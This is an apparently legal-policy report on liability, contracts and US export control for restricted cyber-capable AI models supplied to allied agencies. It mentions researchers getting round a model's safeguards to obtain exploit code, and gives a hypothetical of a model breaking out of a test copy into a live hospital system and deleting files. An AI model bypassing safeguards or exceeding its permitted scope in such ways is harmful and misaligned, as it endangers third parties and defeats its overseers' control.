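# Liability and Contract Terms for Frontier AI Supplied to Allied Institutions

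## How allied institutions get access to frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to supply some of theirs only to organisations they had vetted, for reasons of computer security. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them, but it helps an intruder exploit them just as much. The developers hoped that restricting access would give owners a head start in fixing flaws.

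Some of the vetted organisations are public bodies or operators of essential services in countries friendly to the United States, such as a national cybersecurity agency or a water company. These allied institutions get access through a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted organisations models, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. The developer then depends on people it does not employ, who are often subject to another country's law, to ensure that a dangerous tool is used only for its agreed purpose. If they fail, the person harmed may have had no part in the arrangement, and the agreement between developer and institution partly determines who pays.

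### How restricted access grew

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme mostly loosened safeguards for vetted defenders on models that other customers could also use. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed GPT-5.5 refusing an ordinary user's request for working attack code against a published flaw, but providing the code to a vetted defender. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a tool for trying the attack on a live target.

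The gap between what the public and vetted customers get has since become very wide. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in an internal test, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved customers can use, completed 95%.

Anthropic began with a model that it did not plan to put on general sale at all. Its Project Glasswing opened on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage. (Some law-firm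 notes call the April model Mythos 5. That is a mistake: Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes clear, and it came out in June.)

The April group had about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, with much better representation of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the 200 or more partners with access included governments as well as companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It gave that figure as a reason to provide the model, but the figure also indicates how large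 a claim could follow if somebody used a partner's access to attack that partner's own systems.

Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June to partners who already had the preview, and gave the public Fable 5, a version that blocks security work with both defensive and offensive uses. According to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026), a US export-control order three days later led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone, and the company could restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations only in late June.

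Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers Anthropic has used for vetting since 6 October. Defense Access covers everyday security work. Red Team Access, for up to 75 named users, covers authorised attacks on one's own systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25, covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier. New applicants do not qualify for it merely by operating critical infrastructure, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access.

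OpenAI created a separate access route for governments. In April it showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 US federal security staff and briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the time, government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, a source told Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By 27 May they had their own procedure, Government Trusted Access for Cyber, because public institutions "often have requirements that differ from the private sector", OpenAI's strategy chief Jason Kwon said in DigitalToday's *OpenAI CSO says GTAC broader than Anthropic's Glasswing*. South Korea and Japan joined that day, after the United States and Canada.

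OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* also names Poland. OpenAI now uses the name Daybreak for all of its security work. In August it split the programme into Daybreak Blue, for ordinary defence, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attack work with the specialised models. By 3 September about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, first in the United States and later in partner countries.

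A developer's partnership with a country does not by itself give that country's institutions access. Korean institutions still had to go through authorisation after their government signed up, and OpenAI tells applicants that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access either. Someone drafting for a ministry should therefore expect at least two layers of agreement: an understanding between the developer and the state, which may contain very little about liability, and the terms each agency accepts when it applies.

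### The G7 talks and ENISA's wait

The June order made allied access a subject for heads of government. At the G7 summit in Evian on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted American models. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat as saying that the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters for liability because a country can vouch for the institutions it nominates, and perhaps pay for their failures, whereas a company can draw only on its own assets. The summit did not settle the question, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, found that nothing conclusive came out of the leaders' meeting with the AI companies.

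The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already negotiating. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. Anthropic had turned down one invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. A European Commission spokesman replied that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would use them to get access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told Brussels that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider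 Release* (2026).

The offer came quickly, and the talks then moved on to what a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* called a framework for "secure access" on the European side. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open point was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. A developer that has to enforce its conditions wants to see what the customer is doing, but a security agency has obvious reasons not to let a foreign company look.

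On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was three months after the first partners received it, and ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The export-control order came in the middle of the negotiation, so the contract terms cannot account for all of the delay. But Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had by then supplied ENISA with GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that ENISA could agree terms with an American developer when there were fewer obstacles.

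### The parties

The developer trains the model and sets the terms for its use. Often a second company, the host provider, runs the model for the customer on its own machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do this for Anthropic and were also Glasswing launch partners, so one company can be the host under one agreement and the customer under another. A contract that refers only to "the provider" will leave unclear whether it means the developer or the host.

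Few agencies do all their own security testing, so the institution that is the customer usually relies on contractors, whom Anthropic and OpenAI treat differently. Anthropic tells an organisation that relies on outside testers to have the testing firm apply in its own name. Anthropic then has a direct agreement with the firm and can hold it to its terms. OpenAI's government terms let contractors, integrators and security vendors work under the institution's approval, but only in support of the approved government purpose. Those terms appear, in English, in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the programme's application form. They also make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials, the keys and user accounts through which it reaches the model. The institution therefore answers for its contractors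 and needs a matching promise from them.

Misuse of the model can also harm people who signed none of these contracts. If somebody uses an agency's access to the model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients have no contract with the agency, the developer or the host. Most of the hard questions about liability involve third parties like these.

A government can be a customer whose own agency uses the model, a licensing authority whose permission decides whether a foreign institution gets the model, or a guarantor that promises to cover losses an institution could not pay. The US government may be both a customer and a licensing authority. If an allied government wants its power companies to have access, the developer may ask it to be a guarantor.

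### Three routes to the model

On the direct route, the institution connects to the developer's own service, which lets the developer see more and act faster than on any other route. Anthropic requires organisations in its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The institution's administrators also choose which staff get access to the model and can revoke that access.

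By contrast, under zero data retention the developer keeps no record of what the customer sends or receives. Anthropic allows this for internal work by organisations that already hold an exemption, and it plans a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud space they control. OpenAI's programme does not include zero data retention by default, though Kwon told Korean reporters that some customers have an option without storage. An agency handling secrets may require zero data retention before it signs. After an incident, however, the developer may have no log to prove what the agency's staff did, and the agency may have none to clear them unless it kept its own.

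The second route is through a cloud host, whose system design affects what the developer can see. Anthropic's programme normally requires that a human can review automated safety warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this, so only organisations with a data retention exemption can currently use the programme there. On Google's platform, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. An institution that uses OpenAI's models through Bedrock comes under a different services agreement from the one that governs direct customers. The developer can stop use by cancelling the approval, and the host can also stop it by cutting the connection, since it runs the machines and holds the customer's account. A contract should specify which of them must act and on whose instruction.

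On the third route, the model runs inside a government's own network. This route has the least public documentation. Since 2025, OpenAI has offered US public bodies its models in "secure and compliant environments" and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security, but a secure cloud service differs considerably from a model running on a government's own machines. Who can see and stop use depends on how the parties build the installation. If the network has no outside connection, the developer sees only what the government chooses to send it and can suspend access only if the people running the machines carry out its decision. The developer therefore has to rely on contract terms far more than on the direct route, and compliance is much harder to check.

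An institution can also benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. Both developers let selected security firms build their models into products. The end user receives output such as a list of suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. The security firm becomes the developer's customer, so the institution has a claim only against the firm unless a contract gives it a better one.

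### Misuse, compromise and malfunction

Harm can come about in three ways, and an agreement that runs them together will give bad answers.

Misuse occurs when the institution or its staff use the model illegally or for purposes outside the agreement. For example, an analyst at a cybersecurity agency might have approval to scan the agency's own servers but use the model to break into a foreign company's servers.

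Compromise is use by outsiders who have obtained the access of the institution or its contractor. For example, a criminal group might steal a key from a testing firm's laptop and use it to attack banks. People have already used Mythos Preview without authorisation.

Malfunction is harm that the model itself causes while people use it as agreed. For example, a hospital might ask the model to test a copy of its records system, and the model might find a way from the copy into the live system and delete patient files. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from both misuse and misalignment, in which the model pursues something its users did not intend. It advised customers to use these models in isolated environments away from production systems.

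Real incidents will often fit more than one category. The firm may have left the stolen key exposed by ignoring a rule to replace keys every week, and the hospital may have skipped the isolation that the developer recommended. The categories are still useful because they point to different people. In cases of misuse, the institution had control of the person who did the harm. In cases of compromise, the culprit is usually out of reach, and the dispute is about who failed to protect the access properly. In cases of malfunction, the institution may have done everything right, and attention turns to the developer.

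### Liability to a victim and liability under a contract

Suppose the criminals in the second example cost a bank €10 million. The bank has no agreement with anyone involved, so any claim must come from the general law, such as negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The developer and the institution generally cannot reduce this liability to a victim by agreement between themselves, because the bank did not agree to the reduction.

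The parties who sign a contract are liable to each other for breaking their promises under it. The contract can also shift the cost of a victim's claim from one party to the other after the victim has been paid, mainly through an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses from third-party claims. If the bank sues the developer and wins, and the institution has given the developer an indemnity that covers the event, the institution has to reimburse the developer for the €10 million.

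A liability cap is a contractual limit on what one party can recover from the other. If that indemnity is capped at €2 million, the developer recovers €2 million and bears the other €8 million. The cap does not affect the bank's claim.

Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing a state, at home or abroad, unless the state has consented or an exception applies. If the institution is part of a state and immunity holds, the bank may be unable to sue it and will seek compensation from the developer or the host instead. The developer may then be unable to enforce the indemnity in court either.

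OpenAI's Trusted Access terms include two of these devices. The customer must indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims arising from any use of the customer's credentials that violates the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. As worded, the indemnity covers the dishonest analyst and probably the thief, since both use the credentials for a forbidden purpose. It does not obviously cover a malfunction during permitted work. A government entity is exempt from the indemnity if the law prohibits it from agreeing to one. This exception is different from immunity, which concerns whether anyone can take a public body to court. The exception does not extend to the sentence that removes the limits on liability, so an exempt agency could still face an uncapped claim from OpenAI for breach of the terms.

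## Who may grant access and who may take it away

The terms described so far assume that the developer is free to supply the model. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic could not supply its two newest models to any foreigner without a US government licence. The government was using export control, its power to forbid or license the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Lawyers disagree about whether that power covers a model that stays on the developer's machines while people abroad use it over the internet. No court has settled the question, so an allied institution has to plan as if the power covers such use.

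### How export control reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* begins with an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. If a developer installs a model in a Polish ministry's own data centre, it has to send the ministry the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. That looks like an ordinary transmission abroad, so BIS's legal case for requiring a licence is strongest there.

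The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's home country. Anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counts as foreign, so releasing source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is an export to Canada.

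Whether giving a foreign person access to a hosted model counts as an export depends largely on the meaning of "release". Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A hosted model's user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. A Harvard Law Review essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release, and points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. Commerce could reply that outsiders can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously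 work back from it to the source.

A model's answers may be a better target for control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling the weights, controlling dangerous outputs and controlling all access to the running model. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some of what a model writes, such as help with a cyberattack. This theory should worry vetted institutions more than ordinary users, because the models supplied to vetted institutions are the ones that will write attack code.

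The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The provision BIS used in June allows this when there is an unacceptable risk that specific exports will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department does not publish the letters, so a foreign institution may lose a service under one that it has no right to read.

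### Eighteen days in June

The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release on 9 June, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its host providers, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic considered the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws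 and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before supplying Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, according to the wording reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

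The order left American citizens free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's older models remained available after the US order, as did Mythos Preview for at least some of its early users. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, among those that kept the preview. They probably kept it because the order covered only the two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order set back ENISA, among others, which was still negotiating its terms. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it also set back the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests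 frontier models and was in the middle of evaluating these two.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government to have the order set aside. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), but it did not sue Anthropic.

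Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex. The exemption also covered those entities' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an American power company in the annex could use Mythos 5 again, but ENISA could not.

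On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the company and the administration as settling into "a fragile truce".

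Access to Mythos 5 did not return for everyone at once. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its international partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government over their access. ENISA had to wait until September. Institutions should not assume that access returns when a legal restriction ends.

### Whether the order was lawful

Legion dropped its suit once access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, records the dismissal. Anthropic never sued over the order. The arguments therefore remain untested in court, and Commerce could send the same letter again.

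The government's legal case has some support. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The 2018 export-control statute allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

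The problem with the order is its scope. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of hostile countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. It also cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry has relied on for its view that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

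Four members of Congress also questioned the procedure on 18 June, asking Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

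Legion had also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise major decisions. It also argued that a model's output is informational material, which is protected under sanctions law.

Together, the objections to a worldwide ban on hosted access look stronger than the defence of it, but they would help an allied institution less than they would help Legion. The Harvard essay suggests that Fable 5 might escape the regulations as widely distributed software, but that argument hardly works for a model that only selected partners may use. Even a good legal argument also takes time. Anthropic had 90 minutes, and an institution in the middle of an intrusion may not have much longer.

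European commentators read the episode as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch" over allies. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a response to a real security concern or a misjudgment, but was not aimed at Europe. Christakis seems right about the motive, but the motive makes no difference to the institution's continuity plan.

### Review and selection by the US government

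Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Under the order, a developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to identify "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing.

After June, the scheme no longer seems purely voluntary. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Early review also does not protect a developer from a later order, since the government had already reviewed Fable 5 before it issued one.

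By July, the White House was reportedly deciding who the partners would be. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that both Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the report is consistent with the fact that Anthropic vets Specialized Access applicants jointly with the US government.

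Government testers in allied countries had a similar problem. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before release. In October it dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Such a request is in one way harder for an institution to deal with than the June order, because Lutnick's letter at least came with a licence procedure and a text that somebody could challenge in court.

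### What Anthropic's published terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to business customers, and a negotiated access agreement will often start from them. They let Anthropic terminate immediately, on notice, if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits supply. A European agency contracts with Anthropic's Irish company and would take a dispute to arbitration in Dublin. Even if the agency persuaded the arbitrator that the June order was unlawful, it could still lose if Anthropic reasonably believed, when it terminated, that the law prohibited supply.

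Anthropic may also suspend the service on the same ground, or because supply has become materially more expensive, or because one of its own vendors has cut it off. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause has gone. It accepts no liability for any loss the suspension causes, which probably explains why Legion sued the government. Even without that exclusion, the terms limit most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which could be close to nothing for a partner using free credits.

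If officials informally ask a developer to withhold a model from a foreign agency but no law prohibits supply, the illegality clauses do not obviously apply. Anthropic could still end the whole agreement for convenience, but it would owe the customer 30 days' notice. An institution that negotiates its own agreement should resist wording such as "at the request of any government authority", which would give an informal request the same effect as a legal order.

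### What an institution can ask for instead

A developer cannot promise to keep supplying a model after its government has forbidden it to, but it can promise to take useful steps before, during and after the ban.

Prompt notice costs the developer little. Thirty days is out of the question when the developer itself gets 90 minutes, so the clause should run from the moment the developer learns of the order and should name a contact who answers at night. A workable version might read:

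> If a public authority orders the Developer to stop or restrict supply, the Developer will notify the Institution's duty officer within two hours of receiving the order, unless the law forbids it. The notice will state which authority made the order, which models and users it covers, and whether the Institution may apply for an exemption.

The developer should also promise to seek permission for the institution. The June letter allowed licence applications, and two weeks later Commerce exempted a list of named organisations. An institution can require the developer to apply for a licence within, say, two working days and to propose the institution for any such list. In return, the institution should keep a file ready that records its ownership, purposes and security measures, and the nationalities of the staff who use the model.

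A wind-down period is worth asking for, but it will often fail in the most important case, a government order to stop supply, because continuing may be a crime. The clause can oblige the developer to use whatever period the order allows and to restrict no more than the order requires. Limiting the restriction in this way could hurt an allied institution. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality the next time it receives such an order, American customers may keep the model while foreign ones lose it, and Anthropic will be under much less commercial pressure to get the order lifted.

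The fallback model matters more, because in June the organisations that still had Mythos Preview could carry on with much of their work. An agreement can name an older model, guarantee the institution access to it with the same loosened safeguards, and require the developer to keep it running for a fixed period after releasing its successor. The institution then has to test the older model before it is needed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that rerouting work to another model may conflict with data-handling rules, validation procedures or promises to customers.

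The US government could issue the same kind of order against an older model from the same developer or a model from another American company. For work that cannot stop, an institution needs a model from a different jurisdiction or one whose weights it already holds, though either will probably be less capable. Export rules can also restrict what an institution does with American weights it holds, but the US government cannot disable them remotely.

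The agreement should also protect the institution's own work. Suppose a water company has used the model to find 400 possible flaws in its control software and has checked 60 of them when access ends. Anthropic's terms give the customer ownership of the model's output but end its right to use the service on termination. The agreement should let the institution retrieve its prompts, results and logs for perhaps 90 days after any suspension, in a format that other tools can read. Rozenshtein thinks it arguable that some outputs are controlled technology, in which case the developer may need a licence to hand them over. The water company would therefore be wiser to copy its results to its own systems every day.

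Developers will understandably resist paying compensation when a government suspends access. Institutions could more realistically ask for a refund of prepaid fees and, if the suspension lasts more than 30 days, the right to end the contract without penalty.

### Whether approval makes a government responsible

If Washington decides who gets a model, it can seem unfair for the developer alone to answer for a bad choice. Lutnick's second letter gives this argument some support. Commerce had considered the risk of diversion, Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate, and the annex identified each recipient. If a criminal group then got in through a listed company's stolen account, the government would already have judged a risk much like the one that occurred.

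But approving a recipient is different from choosing one. When Commerce lifted a prohibition in June, Anthropic remained free to refuse any listed organisation. A state that issues a driving licence does not normally pay for the driver's crashes. Commerce was also reviewing whether the model might reach a hostile power, and such a review reveals little about whether a water company replaces its access keys on time. Once access begins, the institution supervises its staff and the developer can often monitor the traffic, while the approving government may see neither the staff's conduct nor the traffic.

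On balance, the case against shared responsibility is stronger than the case for it when a government only holds a veto, but it weakens as the government does more. A government that pressed a developer to accept a customer it would otherwise have refused, or to keep supplying one after the developer had raised an alarm, would have taken over part of the decision that caused the harm. An allied government that nominates its own power companies may come closer to sharing that decision than Washington does, because it can usually inspect them as well.

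Government approval could leave a victim worse off, because a developer might cite it as evidence that it chose its customer with reasonable care. If a court agreed, the developer would owe less and the government would still owe nothing.

The agreement should record who proposed the recipient, who approved it, and what information the approval was based on. The developer can promise that it holds every approval it needs and will pass on any conditions attached. The institution can promise that the information it gave the approving authority was true and that it will report any changes. Neither promise binds the government, so the parties need the government's signature if they expect it to bear part of the loss.

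## How the law divides responsibility before any contract is signed

A victim who signed nothing has to rely on the general law, usually the law of the place where the harm happened. EU courts follow this rule under the Rome II Regulation. If criminals use a stolen key to attack a German bank, German law will normally govern the bank's claim, whatever law the developer and the institution chose for their contract. The victim can argue that somebody was careless (negligence) or that the model was a defective product (product liability). A negligence claim can reach the developer, the host provider or the institution, but the victim has a lot to prove. Product liability requires less proof, but in Europe it protects only individuals, and only against some kinds of loss.

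### Negligence step by step

English and American courts divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and damage. A claim fails if any of the four is missing. Continental codes use other words for broadly similar questions.

Everyone has a duty not to injure others through carelessness, but courts are far more reluctant to hold one person liable for failing to stop another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owner of an empty cinema was not liable when vandals set fire to it and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. Lord Goff listed exceptions, including cases where the defendant controlled the wrongdoer or created a danger that others might foreseeably set off.

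The exception for control applies to an institution, because it employs its analysts and issues their credentials. A victim could argue that the developer created a danger, since it built a tool that writes attack code and chose who would get it. Apparently no court has yet ruled on a model supplied through a trusted-access programme, so this argument is untested. The case against a host provider is weak if the provider merely runs the machines, and much stronger if the thief got in through the provider's own login system.

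A defendant breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Following industry custom is not always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, can gain legal force in the same way, as evidence of reasonable practice.

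A developer's own documents can also be evidence. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers that follow the EU's code of practice should assign four roles for each serious risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A victim's lawyer would ask who at the developer owned the risk that a customer's key would be stolen. The access agreement may be equally useful evidence. If it requires customers to replace their keys every week but the developer never checks whether they do, the developer has admitted in writing that the precaution was reasonable.

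The victim must also prove that the harm would not have happened without the breach, which can be hard with AI. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic replied that less capable models found the same flaws. A developer could similarly argue to the bank that the thieves would have succeeded with a publicly available model. That defence gets stronger as public models catch up, so a developer's exposure to liability for a restricted model is probably greatest in the months after its release.

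Finally, the loss must be of a kind that the law compensates. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The Court of Appeal let the company recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for four more melts that it could not carry out while the power was off. Lawyers call this second kind of loss pure economic loss. English and American courts rarely compensate it in negligence claims between strangers, and German courts are also restrictive, while French law is more generous. Much of the harm from cyberattacks is purely financial, and the bank's €10 million may be mostly of this kind. Lawyers still disagree about whether deleting data counts as physical damage.

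If several defendants are liable for the same damage, English law lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them, who can then recover a share from the others. Many American states limit each defendant's liability to its own share, at least in some cases. A victim who can collect the whole sum from one defendant has reason to sue the richest, which will often be the developer or the host, even if the institution was more careless.

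### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

A deliberate crime by somebody else usually "breaks the chain of causation", which means the person whose carelessness came earlier does not have to pay. The main exception is when the crime was the very risk that the neglected precaution was meant to prevent. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because people lock doors to keep thieves out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, contains much the same rule.

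Like the decorator, a testing firm that leaves an access key exposed on a laptop could not easily call the theft unforeseeable. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. Outsiders have already used Mythos Preview without authorisation.

The exception does not apply if the missing precaution had a different purpose. Suppose a hospital ignores advice to keep the model away from its live systems, and a clerk later sells a password to criminals, who use the model against a bank. Isolating the model would have protected the hospital's own records but would not have stopped the clerk. The bank would have to find some other fault by the hospital, such as poor control of passwords.

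An agency may also be liable when its staff misuse the model, because an employer often has to pay for its employees' wrongs even if it was not careless itself. This is called vicarious liability. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable to staff whose payroll data an internal auditor had put online, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta. Similarly, if an analyst uses the model to settle a private score, the victim might have no vicarious liability claim against the agency. The agency is much more clearly responsible for an analyst who goes beyond the agreed targets in the hope of pleasing a supervisor, unless immunity protects it from suit.

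Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to be liable for other people's misuse, as nuclear operators are for harm by third parties if the plant's security was inadequate. The comparison seems to fit institutions and hosts better than developers. A nuclear operator guards its own site, but even if a developer's servers are secure, the key to them may be on a contractor's laptop.

### Product liability and the hosted model

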